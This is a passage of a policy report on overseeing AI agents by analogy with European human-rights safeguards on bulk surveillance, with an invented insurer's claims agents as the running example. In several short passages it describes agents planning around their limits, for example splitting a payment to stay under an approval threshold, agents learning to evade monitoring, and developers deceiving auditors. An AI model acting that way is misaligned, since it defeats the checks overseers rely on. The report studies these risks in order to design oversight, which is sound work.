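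The calculation also assumes that software sorts the actions correctly. If it wrongly treated one in 100,000 of the remaining calls as harmless, about 50 high-consequence actions a day would go ahead unchecked. Even perfect sorting would miss harm that arises from a series of ordinary actions, as when Anthropic's shop agent gave one discount after another. The poor results of human review in Claude Code also give reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that employees stay attentive for a whole shift.

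Checks also cause delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that software track which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another, so that the agent can continue with unrelated work while one action waits for approval. This would help when a claim has several independent parts, but not when everything depends on the refusal. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. The Court answered a comparable objection about selectors with approval by category.

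### Sharing, expiry, supervision and review

The fifth criterion limits what an agency may pass on. Under British rules, a recipient had to need the material for an authorised purpose and could receive only as much as that purpose required. If an extract or summary was enough, the recipient got only that. Foreign partners could not pass the material to a third country without the supplying agency's agreement, and had to return or destroy it once they no longer needed it. The insurer's agents would need similar rules for medical files, especially when they exchange information with another company's agents.

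An agent can pass on permissions as well as information when it starts other agents to do part of its task, for example to contact ten clinics at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, says the new agents should generally receive only a subset of the first agent's permissions. Otherwise an operator could obtain approval for a tightly restricted agent that then delegated its work to a less restricted one. The *Singapore Consensus* would make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for coherent oversight of the whole chain.

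Time limits, the subject of the sixth criterion, make an operator justify its agents again. A British agency that wanted to renew a warrant had to assess the interception's value so far and explain why it was still necessary. The minister had to cancel the warrant early if the interception was no longer necessary. Swedish law contained no such duty, according to *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. An operator would also need to be able to withdraw permission mid-task. *Authorization Architectures* considers a consent screen at the start insufficient, because the agent may do something unexpected hours later.

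Deletion is less straightforward. British agencies had to set a maximum storage period for each type of unanalysed material, agree it with the Interception of Communications Commissioner and, where possible, automate deletion. An operator could follow the same procedure. But the agent record contains both the evidence a supervisor needs and the personal data the operator should delete, so the insurer would probably have to store the two separately and keep the record of actions longer.

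The seventh criterion requires an independent supervisor with powers to deal with violations. The British Commissioner's inspectors selected warrants to cover different types of crime and threat, and focused on cases of particular interest or sensitivity, rather than choosing purely at random. They also examined urgent approvals, and reviewed reported errors and the steps taken to prevent them from recurring. A supervisor of agents could use the same methods on refusals, emergency permissions and newly added categories. It should also sample the millions of calls that no employee checks, to find out whether the software sorts them correctly. Just as the Swedish Inspectorate can stop an operation, the supervisor would be able to suspend an action category or an entire deployment.

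Under the eighth criterion, people need an independent body that can review what happened and make binding decisions. Their right to complain should not depend on the operator telling them that an agent was involved. The insurer's complaints body would have to be separate from its supervisor, to avoid the conflict of roles that the Court criticised in Sweden. The complaints body could reverse a refusal or order the insurer to delete data, but it would need the agent record to establish why the agent acted.

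These requirements could be stricter for some operators than for others, since the Court assesses a system as a whole. An operator whose agents only read public web pages might need little more than a list of purposes and occasional inspections. For the insurer, a good complaints procedure would not make up for having no checks on refusals.

The Court also asks whether the law defines these safeguards, and an operator's internal policy would not meet that standard. But a statute need not contain every detail. The Court took account of Britain's code of practice on interception, which was public and approved by both houses of parliament. A regulator could publish a similar code of action categories for insurers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI laboratories, proposes starting supervision by contract while legislators write the law. Funders, insurers, cloud providers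 and customers would make supervision a condition of doing business. The paper concedes that a contract will not restrain a laboratory that is unwilling to be supervised.

*Who Can Say No?* also raises an objection to borrowing from other fields. It surveys existing oversight mechanisms and concludes that they suit slower activities within one country, where people can describe the risks in advance and undo most of the harm. The rules for bulk interception fit agents better than that conclusion suggests in some respects, since the Court designed them for large volumes and included transfers across borders. They do not help much with irreversible harm, because a court that can order an agency to destroy its copy of an email still cannot reverse the sending of one.

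The paper's other concern is that an AI system, unlike a selector, can read the rules that limit it and plan around them. If the insurer's agent may pay up to €5,000 without a check, it could split an €8,000 payment in two. A rule on daily totals would prevent this, but the approving body would have to anticipate other workarounds, which the Swedish court never has to do for a search term.

### The nearest published proposals

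Four proposals resemble parts of this scheme, but none fully compares surveillance safeguards with oversight of AI agents. Two grew out of the oversight of intelligence agencies, one comes from a surveillance overseer's advisers, and the fourth draws on contract law and computer science.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations. The duty would cover systems that can start such operations without a human approving each one, if they could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to state who authorised the deployment, its targets and its foreseeable side effects, and confirm that someone had assessed its proportionality. In a closed session, the oversight body could question the staff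 who carried out the internal review, and it would publish a finding with the secret parts removed. Malik and colleagues expect officials to find it harder to sustain a false account under questioning than in a written summary, but they know of no direct test of this.

The proposal gives an overseer much of the information that the Court's authorising body would need, but not the power to refuse. The system may already be running when the overseer receives the notice. The proposal also covers only states and excludes purely defensive tools, so the insurer's agents would fall outside it on both grounds.

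A legislator might still learn from Malik and colleagues' comparison of oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. Bodies in at most one country could lawfully receive such a notice today. Australian law lets the country's committee see secret material but forbids it to review particular operations. Britain's committee may consider an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of anything still under way. Only the American intelligence committees qualify, and only for covert action, because military cyber operations follow different rules. Malik and colleagues prefer the Canadian approach, under which a minister can delay a review of a continuing operation but must give reasons, and the delay ends when the operation does.

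American law also shows that effective oversight depends on what information the overseer receives. The defence secretary must tell Congress within 48 hours about certain sensitive military operations, mainly those to kill or capture particular people. For offensive cyber operations, the law requires only a quarterly briefing. Malik and colleagues object that a quarterly summary cannot show who authorised any particular autonomous system. Similarly, a regulator that received only an operator's quarterly total of tool calls could not tell who authorised any particular call.

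The proposal closest to the idea of action categories is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). An operator would enter each agent in an independent public registry and attach rules that software can apply. Before the agent acts, the software checks the action against the rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, forward or escalate. Only escalated actions reach a person. Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance" and compare it to setting the prices at which an investor will buy and sell shares. One person can then govern far more actions than anyone could approve one by one.

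The design deals with several weaknesses of individual approval. The agent cannot suppress an escalation, and the software carries out exactly the action that the person approved. The rules also cap the number of escalations. Above the cap, the software narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver, so the agent cannot wear down a reviewer with requests. Blycha and colleagues expect to add a component that learns from past decisions and could restrict an agent further but never give it more authority.

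Their paper acknowledges that the software cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. An agent could stay below its spending limit, deal only with approved partners and still mislead customers about prices. For such cases, they propose adding an AI evaluator that judges actions against standards written in ordinary language. The design also does not prevent a person from approving an action carelessly, although it records the approval. Simulations to measure how much harm the system avoids are still under way.

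The architecture is strong on the Court's fourth criterion and has detailed rules on delegation and expiry. It is weaker on the third, because a responsible person at the operator approves the rules. Legislation could set minimum requirements, and other companies' software would check an agent's dealings with those companies. But no one, including the registry, would have to decide before an operation begins whether the whole of it is proportionate, as Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court does.

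Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, recommends the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for overseeing the AI that national security agencies use. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to secret documents and agency staff. The article would give an AI overseer a wider mandate, including the first decision to deploy a system, and would require agencies to notify the overseer of every existing or proposed system. The overseer's members would work full time and could set up a committee of outside technical experts.

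The overseer could recommend that an agency stop using a system, but could not order it to. The Court's criteria require stronger powers. Just Security itself says the board is no substitute for notifying individuals and giving them remedies.

The board's mandate has also far exceeded its resources. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one identified as a technologist, and an annual budget of $12.3 million, whereas the United States had spent around $175 billion on counterterrorism in 2018. Between its creation in 2007 and the time of the article, the board published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, and vacancies often prevented it from working at all. A supervisor of commercial agents would oversee many more organisations, so it would depend even more on operators' own records and on careful sampling.

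The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) comes from the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the body that oversees the use of surveillance powers in Britain. The Aid lists questions about an AI model at four stages: concept, development, operation and the use of results. It builds on a framework by CETaS (2023), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. That framework assesses how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy and is meant to supplement existing approval procedures.

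Several of the Aid's questions would suit an application to use agents. They include why AI is more appropriate than another automated method, and whether the organisation can halt a model at various stages to avoid producing unnecessary results. Another is whether the volume is too high for human inspection, which is the problem the insurer's 52 shifts are meant to solve. Others are whether one model's results go straight into another without human intervention, and whether human judgement is involved before a result triggers another AI tool.

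The panel wrote the Aid for more than intelligence agencies, so an insurer could use it today. But it assesses models and their data, not the individual actions of an agent. It has no correct or incorrect answers, so no score would require an operator to stop. It is also not the legal test of proportionality under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, and IPCO states that it does not represent the office's own policy.

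## The case that such safeguards legitimise the power they regulate

The scheme for the insurer assumes that agents may settle claims as long as there are enough checks on them. Critics of the surveillance judgments object to the same assumption about bulk interception. In their view, the European Court of Human Rights never properly examined whether the practice is justified, and the safeguards it requires now make an unjustified power look lawful. They call this approach proceduralism because the judges review how a state makes its decisions but largely not what it decides.

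The most detailed version of the argument is in *National Security as Exception* (2026), by Duroy, a specialist in intelligence law, and Scheinin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. They argue that the Court has given up structured proportionality review in mass surveillance cases, and that this has turned national security from a possible justification for limiting the right to privacy into an exception to it. They also think the eight criteria show governments how to make intrusive surveillance appear to comply with the Convention.

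### The five steps of proportionality review

Proportionality review is a series of tests that a court applies to any limit on a right. Suppose a state intercepts a cable to look for unknown terrorists and picks up the Beirut clerk's email. Duroy and Scheinin would have a court take five steps:

1. The measure must leave the core of the right untouched. Some intrusions are so deep that no reason can justify them, and if this is one of them, the state loses at once.
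2. The measure must have a basis in law, and the law must be clear enough for people to know when the state may use it.
3. It must serve a legitimate aim, such as national security.
4. It must be necessary. The state has to show that interception really helps to find terrorists, and that a less intrusive method, such as tapping people it already suspects, would not achieve the same.
5. Its benefit must outweigh its harm. The court estimates how much security the interception delivers and how much privacy it costs, and compares the two.

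According to Duroy and Scheinin, the Court took only the second step in the British and Swedish cases and presumed that the state would pass the others. It described bulk interception as "valuable" and of "vital importance", although the public had seen no evidence of what it achieved. They count 60 uses of the word "proportionality" in the British judgment and 18 in the Swedish one, and report that whenever the Court uses the word in its own assessment, it is describing what national authorities must weigh.

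This is nearly right. The Court does observe in one passage that Britain's focus on external communications is relevant to proportionality, because a state may have less intrusive ways of monitoring people on its own territory. But this passing remark falls far short of the comparison in the fifth step.

In allowing bulk interception, the majority of the European Court of Human Rights pointed to international networks of terrorists, traffickers and hostile states that can communicate undetected, and to cyberattacks, which exist only in the digital world and can only be detected there. The court examined legality and necessity together, on the theory that adequate safeguards keep surveillance to the necessary minimum. Some scholars defend this approach as proper restraint by an international court, arguing that national authorities should be the first to decide what their security requires.

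Duroy and Scheinin suspect a less respectable motive. The judges may have wanted to avoid another conflict with Western European governments, which had contested the Court's authority for years, especially over terrorism and migration. The Court was much less trusting in cases against Russia and Hungary. It expected Hungary to prove with examples that its supervision worked.

Watt (2021), in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance*, instead distinguishes the cases by the target of the surveillance. The Russian and Hungarian cases concerned surveillance of a state's own population, while the British and Swedish systems were aimed mainly at foreign communications. This could explain the difference without favouritism, though Watt doubts that human rights law should protect foreigners less. She also cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who thinks the judgment will normalise mass surveillance for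 decades.

Monika Zalnieriute, another legal scholar, has called the Court's attitude "procedural fetishism", a phrase that Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) repeats. In a later commentary on *Big Brother Watch*, Zalnieriute (2022) argues that the judges treat mass surveillance as inevitable. In the Swedish case, they accepted that no alternative or combination of alternatives could replace bulk interception. Someone who starts from that belief has no reason to take the fourth step and only has to design the safeguards.

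### What the separate opinions objected to

All the judges in *Big Brother Watch* agreed that Britain's bulk interception had violated privacy, but five signed separate opinions, disagreeing with the majority to very different degrees.

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went furthest, objecting that the Court had decided the case without basic facts, such as how many bearers Britain intercepted, how it chose them, and how many selectors it used. He wrote that the government's case amounted to "trust us". Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation had studied a great deal of secret material, but the Court had not.

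He also found the argument against requiring suspicion circular. The government said that bulk interception could not depend on reasonable suspicion because it was untargeted, but it was untargeted only because the law required no suspicion. He wrote that a society that treats everyone as a potential suspect is "more akin to a police state than to a democratic society". By his count, 23 European states prohibited untargeted bulk interception, explicitly or implicitly, and only seven operated it.

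Pinto de Albuquerque would allow agencies to search only for messages to and from people they reasonably suspect of serious offences or of activities that harm national security. A judge would have to approve each bearer and each strong selector, and follow the operation to its end. This would rule out searches for unknown suspects, which the majority regarded as the main purpose of the system. But software would still have to scan everyone's traffic on a link to find one person's messages, so even the strictest judge in the case would have kept a version of the first stage under these safeguards.

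Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak accepted much of the majority's framework. But they thought the eight criteria set no minimum standards of their own and gave individuals no clear substantive protection against disproportionate surveillance. The majority's "global assessment" is part of this problem because it allows trade-offs. They also warned that police work might gradually move from targeted surveillance to bulk interception, since serious crime was a permitted ground for it.

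A fourth judge, Ranzoni, joined them in a narrower dissent. Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak*, objected only to the rules on material that Britain requested from foreign services. The majority did not require independent approval for such requests and relied partly on a legal rule against using them to get round domestic law. The four judges replied that a rule against misuse cannot also be the safeguard that prevents it, and that someone must be able to make sure officials obey the rule. They were asking for more procedure, so their dissent gives little support to the critics of proceduralism.

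### Evidence on usefulness

To take the fourth and fifth steps, a court would need to know what bulk interception achieves. Duroy and Scheinin rely mainly on SURVEILLE, an EU research project in which experts from several disciplines assessed surveillance technologies in 2015. The experts gave mass surveillance at best a medium score for usability and found that it intruded extremely deeply on human rights. They concluded that it either violated the core of privacy or could not be proportionate. Targeted surveillance of people already under suspicion scored much higher for usefulness.

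The scores are expert judgements, not counts of attacks prevented. They also do not come from a neutral outsider, because Scheinin was then a professor at the European University Institute, which hosts the project's website.

The statistical argument, which is easier to check, is that terrorists are so rare that even an accurate search mostly flags innocent people. In a population of 10 million with 100 terrorists, software that recognises 99 per cent of terrorists and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 terrorists and about 100,000 innocent people. About one in a thousand of those flagged would be a terrorist. Duroy and Scheinin cite a similar estimate for facial recognition.

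The software still helps, because an analyst who has to examine 100,000 people is better off than one who has to examine 10 million. But the search intrudes on a very large number of innocent people for each terrorist it finds. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. Malicious software can leave a technical trace that a search term matches exactly, so there may be far fewer false alarms.

Governments have published little evidence of their own. The Independent Reviewer's 2015 report, *A Question of Trust*, briefly described six cases in which bulk interception had helped. Duroy and Scheinin point out that none of the descriptions shows an investigation beginning with a bulk search. In at least four cases, and possibly all six, the agency used intercepted data to follow up an existing suspicion. That undermines the claim that bulk interception discovers unknown threats, but successfully following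 up a suspicion is still a benefit that a court would have to count.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly was also sceptical, noting in a 2015 resolution that independent American reviews had found no sign that mass surveillance helped to prevent terrorist attacks. The European Court of Human Rights quotes the resolution in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Taken together, the evidence gives good reason to doubt the value of bulk interception against terrorism. It bears much less on espionage and cyberattacks, and the judges could have asked for more evidence on all three.

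### The powers that states legalised afterwards

Duroy and Scheinin argue that the judgments encouraged states to legalise other forms of surveillance. In May 2023, France passed a law for the Paris Olympics that permits algorithmic video surveillance, in which software searches camera images for particular people, objects or situations. In March 2025, Hungary allowed its police to use facial recognition for every type of minor offence. In March 2026, Sweden's government proposed letting police use real-time facial recognition.

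The EU's AI Act followed a similar course. Its negotiators at first wanted to ban automated facial recognition in public spaces, but the version that the European Parliament passed in March 2024 contained many exceptions, including for homicide, drug trafficking and the prevention of terrorist attacks. The Act allows real-time use in these cases if a court or an administrative authority approves it.

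The timing does not show that the Strasbourg judgments caused these changes. Toulouse had used algorithmic video surveillance without a legal basis since 2016. In October 2020, seven months before *Big Brother Watch*, the EU's top court accepted indiscriminate data retention for serious threats to national security, having previously rejected it. Zalnieriute thinks the Strasbourg court's approach, already visible in a 2018 ruling, probably influenced the EU court, but she offers no direct evidence. Duroy and Scheinin themselves say the Strasbourg court is not responsible for what individual states decide.

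A more modest version of their claim is convincing. If judges mainly check whether a law exists and contains safeguards, a government has good reason to pass a law authorising what its police already do, and little reason to find out whether it works. For example, Duroy and Scheinin found no evidence, in the French law or the public debate, that the cameras' benefits outweighed their harm. But citizens can debate, challenge and repeal a public law, which they cannot do with a secret practice.

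Some surveillance systems have failed the criteria. Britain and Sweden both lost, and a Swiss court that applied the criteria held that interception must end unless parliament repairs the system. Critics can answer that these defeats identified defects that a legislature could fix. Britain had already replaced its law by the time it lost, and the new one added a judge's approval to warrants. That is an improvement for people whose messages an agency might search without good reason, but it does not address the objection that nobody should collect those messages at all.

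### *Podchasov* and the core of privacy

The critics propose instead a limit that no safeguard can overcome, and they find the beginnings of one in *Podchasov*. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all communications for six months and the metadata for a year. Services also had to give the security service, the FSB, round-the-clock remote access and help it decrypt messages.

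In 2017, the FSB ordered the messaging service Telegram to help it read the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. The users had used end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices held the keys. Telegram refused because it could obtain these keys only by weakening the encryption for everyone. One Moscow court fined the company and another ordered the service blocked. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained that the FSB would be able to read everybody's messages.

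The Court agreed that the law violated his privacy. It said the law "impairs the very essence of the right to respect for private life" because it gave the authorities general access to the content of messages without sufficient safeguards.

Duroy and Scheinin take this to confirm that privacy has an inviolable core. They distinguish between principles, which a court can weigh against other interests, and rules, which settle a case on their own. Most of the right to privacy is a principle, but its core, a person's freedom to choose what to share and with whom, is a rule. To keep trivial information out, they limit the core to intimate subjects, such as feelings and health, and to close or confidential relationships, such as those with a spouse, doctor, lawyer or priest. Suspicionless mass surveillance violates this core. Surveillance of one person on concrete suspicion may not, in which case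 a court would go on to the remaining steps.

*Podchasov* supports this theory only in part. The words "without sufficient safeguards" leave open whether a state could make general access lawful by adding them, as Duroy and Scheinin acknowledge. The Court also found the duty to decrypt messages disproportionate, so it did not decide the whole case by an absolute rule. A Verfassungsblog post criticises the Court for not settling whether storing everyone's messages is unlawful in itself. Two days later, in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, another group of the Court's judges rejected mass retention of metadata as such.

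*Podchasov* is also hard to reconcile with the British and Swedish judgments. Duroy and Scheinin mention one possible distinction, that those two cases primarily involved metadata, but reject it because metadata can be just as revealing. The distinction is also doubtful because the Court examined Britain's interception of content at length. Duroy and Scheinin suspect that the judges simply trust Western European governments more, and they fear that *Podchasov* will remain an isolated ruling unless the Court applies the same limit to one of those governments.

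### Whether some actions should be delegated at all

None of these critics writes about AI agents that take actions, so applying their argument to the insurer is an inference. The outside body in the insurer's scheme could reject the application, but it would start from the insurer's list of what the agents should do, and no action would be off limits in advance. If employees approved nearly every refusal the agents proposed, the insurer could still show a regulator a complete set of human approvals.

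Under full proportionality review, the insurer would also have to show that its agents settle claims faster or more cheaply, and that a milder arrangement, in which agents collect the documents and employees decide, would not achieve most of the benefit. The body would then weigh that benefit against the harm of wrong refusals. Duroy and Scheinin warn that the people who benefit from such a trade-off are often not the people it harms. Here the insurer and customers who get their money sooner would benefit, while a few people would wrongly be refused theirs.

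Such a review should be easier for agents than for surveillance. The insurer could give the same thousand old claims to its agents and its employees and count how many each group wrongly refused. It could not cite national security to withhold the results.

The Court let states decide whether to intercept communications mainly because it is an international court reviewing how governments protect national security. A parliament that regulates insurers also has no comparable reason to let them decide which work to hand over to agents. If the parliament copied the eight criteria without adding the missing steps, it would give companies the deference that the Court meant for states.

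Some limits could be rules that no approval can override. One could protect the core of privacy. A claimant who sends the insurer a medical file has chosen to share it for that claim, so an agent may read it. If the agent then searched the claimant's letters to a therapist in a connected mailbox, it would override that choice, whatever category the body had approved. Another rule could follow the Federal Constitutional Court, which allowed suspicionless surveillance only by an authority without operational powers. By analogy, an agent that searches everybody's data should not also be able to freeze accounts or cancel policies based on what it finds.

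Politicians have proposed broader prohibitions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which has not passed it. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Because the bill targets capabilities, it might not cover a simple claims agent, however harmful the agent's refusals. Casar's narrower idea, a ban on AI that builds better AI, is closer to the critics' argument because it would prohibit delegating a particular activity to AI.

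Prohibitions also have weaknesses. Legislators must define what they forbid, and the magazine's headline shows how quickly opponents will call a definition too broad. The history of the AI Act shows that exceptions can severely weaken a ban before it becomes law. Prohibitions also have to be enforced, as the four dissenting judges said of foreign intelligence. If a law prohibited agents from reading a claimant's letters to a lawyer, a supervisor would still need access to the agent record to find out whether an agent had read them.

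## The case for bank-style supervisors and professional auditors instead

Bank supervisors already have the kind of access that enforcing such a prohibition would require. At the largest American banks, they can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff, and they do so year-round. Several writers on AI regulation therefore want to borrow from finance and, to a lesser extent, nuclear power. Some would assign government supervisors to AI companies. Others would have professional auditors check the companies' safety practices, or have software monitor agents as they work. Most of these proposals concern developers, the companies that build AI models. None of the proposals builds on the surveillance cases, so this report's comparisons with those cases are inferences.

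### Supervisors who stay

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as the power to obtain information that a company does not publish and to use judgement in deciding how to act on it. He proposes that the law prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would first receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could then ask about anything that worried them. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

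A judge who authorises surveillance acts mainly when an agency applies for a permit or an extension, whereas bank supervisors monitor banks routinely. Large banks send in daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Supervisors also meet managers regularly and can ask them how they became comfortable with a particular decision. Less often, supervisors examine one topic in depth.

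Bank supervisors mainly judge whether a bank manages its risks well, and leave individual decisions to the bank. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's summary is misleading. At the invented insurer, a supervisor might first ask how the company trains the employees who check refusals, and read a few hundred refused claims only if the answer was unconvincing.

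The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at power plants. Bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and though some American agencies keep staff in the banks' offices, British ones mostly do not. Having the same people follow the same company for years matters more than having them on site. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies.

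ARI, an American advocacy group, imagines a similar arrangement for AI, with 10 to 12 federal examiners working permanently at a company that cannot refuse them. In *Send them in*, Leicht suggests having a few outsiders read the company's internal chat, look through logs and talk to executives. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions inside the company, such as how to set up a training run, and that the government may need to act long before a release. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though voluntarily.

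Placing a team of ARI's size at each of a dozen developers would take 120 to 144 examiners, which a government could afford. If 10,000 companies ran agents like the insurer's, the same arrangement would take at least 100,000. Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks the leading developers meet this test. Most companies that only use agents probably do not, although insurers already have financial supervisors, who could also examine their agents.

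The main danger is capture, in which supervisors come to favour the companies they oversee. They may hope for a better-paid job at one of these companies, or adopt the outlook of the staff they meet every day. Capture is easier when supervisors have discretion, and outsiders are less likely to notice it because the work is confidential. Wills would rotate supervisors between companies at least every five years, move some of their work off site, and make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He would also have them examine the same issue at several companies at once, divide responsibility among overlapping agencies, and have other organisations review their work. Supervisory teams could also assign someone to argue against the prevailing view.

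Some of these measures have drawbacks that are particularly serious for AI. Rotation removes people just when they know a company well, and that knowledge was the reason for having a dedicated team. A long waiting period may also discourage experts from joining the government, since AI companies pay much more. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public and make important decisions will attract enough of them.

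An article in Lawfare proposes that a private industry body write and enforce rules for AI companies under the supervision of a government agency, as FINRA does for American securities firms. Drawing on the industry's own expertise could ease the shortage of experts, but it would give the companies influence over the rules from the start.

### Auditors from outside and inside

Investors who cannot inspect a company's books rely on an accountant who has. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want something similar for the most capable AI systems. Private auditors would verify what developers claim about safety and security, and compare their practices with the developers' own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The proposal has eight principles:

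1. Audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as pursuing the wrong goal, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.
2. Auditors examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.
3. Each audit states how much confidence its conclusions deserve.
4. Auditors get deep access to confidential information under strict security.
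5. Monitoring continues between audits, and a conclusion lapses when the facts behind it change.
6. Auditors are expert and independent, disclose their financial ties, and observe a waiting period when they move to or from the industry.
7. They follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and the company can correct factual errors.
8. Reports have a standard structure, with a public version and a full version for the board and sometimes the regulator.

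The confidence described in the third principle has four grades, called AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine its risks more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit can't rule out significant deception.

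The surveillance judgments contain no such scale, but a supervisor of agents could use one. A supervisor who reads 500 refusals selected by the insurer can conclude much less than one who reads 500 drawn at random from the complete record, so the supervisor should state in the report how the sample was chosen.

The fifth principle also helps answer whether an upgrade to a new model requires a new approval, which surveillance law leaves open. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit conclusion. If the insurer's audit assumed a particular model, the conclusion would lapse when the insurer replaced that model. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and leave changes in settings to automated monitoring.

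Companies can also have their own auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports directly to the board, so that the managers whose work it checks do not control what it reports. The team could audit at three levels. Model audits test, for example, whether a filter blocks dangerous answers. System audits check the surrounding controls, such as logging and access to unreleased models. Governance audits examine who can stop a release and whether anyone can override them.

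Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major release roughly every 110 days, so an annual check would miss a lot. Governance changes more slowly and is cheaper to audit. A company could combine a permanent head of audit with outside specialists and give the most sensitive information only to its own staff.

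The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages systemic risks adequately. It does not require them to set up an internal audit team for this. Like the officials who reviewed GCHQ's warrant applications, such a team could not replace an independent body, because it would work for the company it audits.

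External auditors can also be too dependent on a company that chooses and pays them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals to license private organisations that would compete to certify developers. It proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

### Watching agents while they run

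Even a thorough annual audit could come too late, because the insurer's agents would make about 1.8 billion tool calls between audits. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a regulator can learn less from an agent's past behavior than from a person's. An agent may not behave the same way twice, so it is hard to predict from one breach what it or a similar agent will do next.

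They also point out a perverse incentive. A company that monitors its agents closely produces evidence that a regulator can use against it, while one that hardly monitors them can plead ignorance. This supports the surveillance courts' insistence that the law itself require detailed records, because a company left to choose might prefer not to know what its agents are doing.

Reed and colleagues conclude that human reviewers need access to logs, test results and documentation while the system is running, and perhaps the power to suspend it. They expect AI systems to do most of the supervising, because people could not follow so much activity unaided.

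The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, may move in this direction. Its board asked Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. In *The Mills Review* (2026), he expects people to move from doing tasks themselves to approving what AI prepares, and in some areas to only observing while it acts within agreed limits. One of his seven recommendations is an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would use AI to detect problems across many firms at once. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* reports that the FCA indicated at the review's launch that it expects to move towards this model, though the decision rests with the FCA's board and executives.

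Mills worries most about harm that no single firm can see. Suppose ten insurers use agents built on the same model, and an update makes the model misread a common type of doctor's letter. Each insurer might notice a few odd refusals, while a supervisor with data from all ten could recognise the cause within days. A body that approved each insurer's agents separately would probably miss the problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors similarly examined banks individually and neglected the risks that banks posed to one another. They have since made more use of stress tests and of examinations that cover several banks.

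Automated supervision also has weaknesses. Reed and colleagues warn that training may teach agents to get around monitoring that keeps them from their goal. A supervisor's AI built on the same model as the agents might also misread the doctor's letter. Mills says AI should support human supervisors.

Responsibility is also harder to assign than in surveillance, where an agency answers for its own searches. The insurer may buy its agents from a company that adapted another company's model, and none of the three knows all the risks. British financial rules already address part of this problem. A firm that outsources important work must ensure that its supplier cooperates with the FCA and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system.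 The supplier must then assess itself annually and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to become candidates for designation once British finance depends on them.

### What the surveillance model adds

Resident supervisors, auditors and automated monitoring all focus on a company and its systems rather than on individual operations, and aim to correct problems while the system is running. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits problems that develop gradually. A body that had approved "discounts" for Anthropic's shop agent might have learned about the losses only when the permission came up for renewal, whereas a supervisor reading weekly accounts could have intervened much sooner.

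Defenders of the surveillance model can reply that its seventh criterion already requires continuous supervision, and that Switzerland failed partly because its inspectors visited too rarely. Applying the criteria seriously to a large developer would require something close to a resident team, and overseers could learn how to run one from bank supervision.

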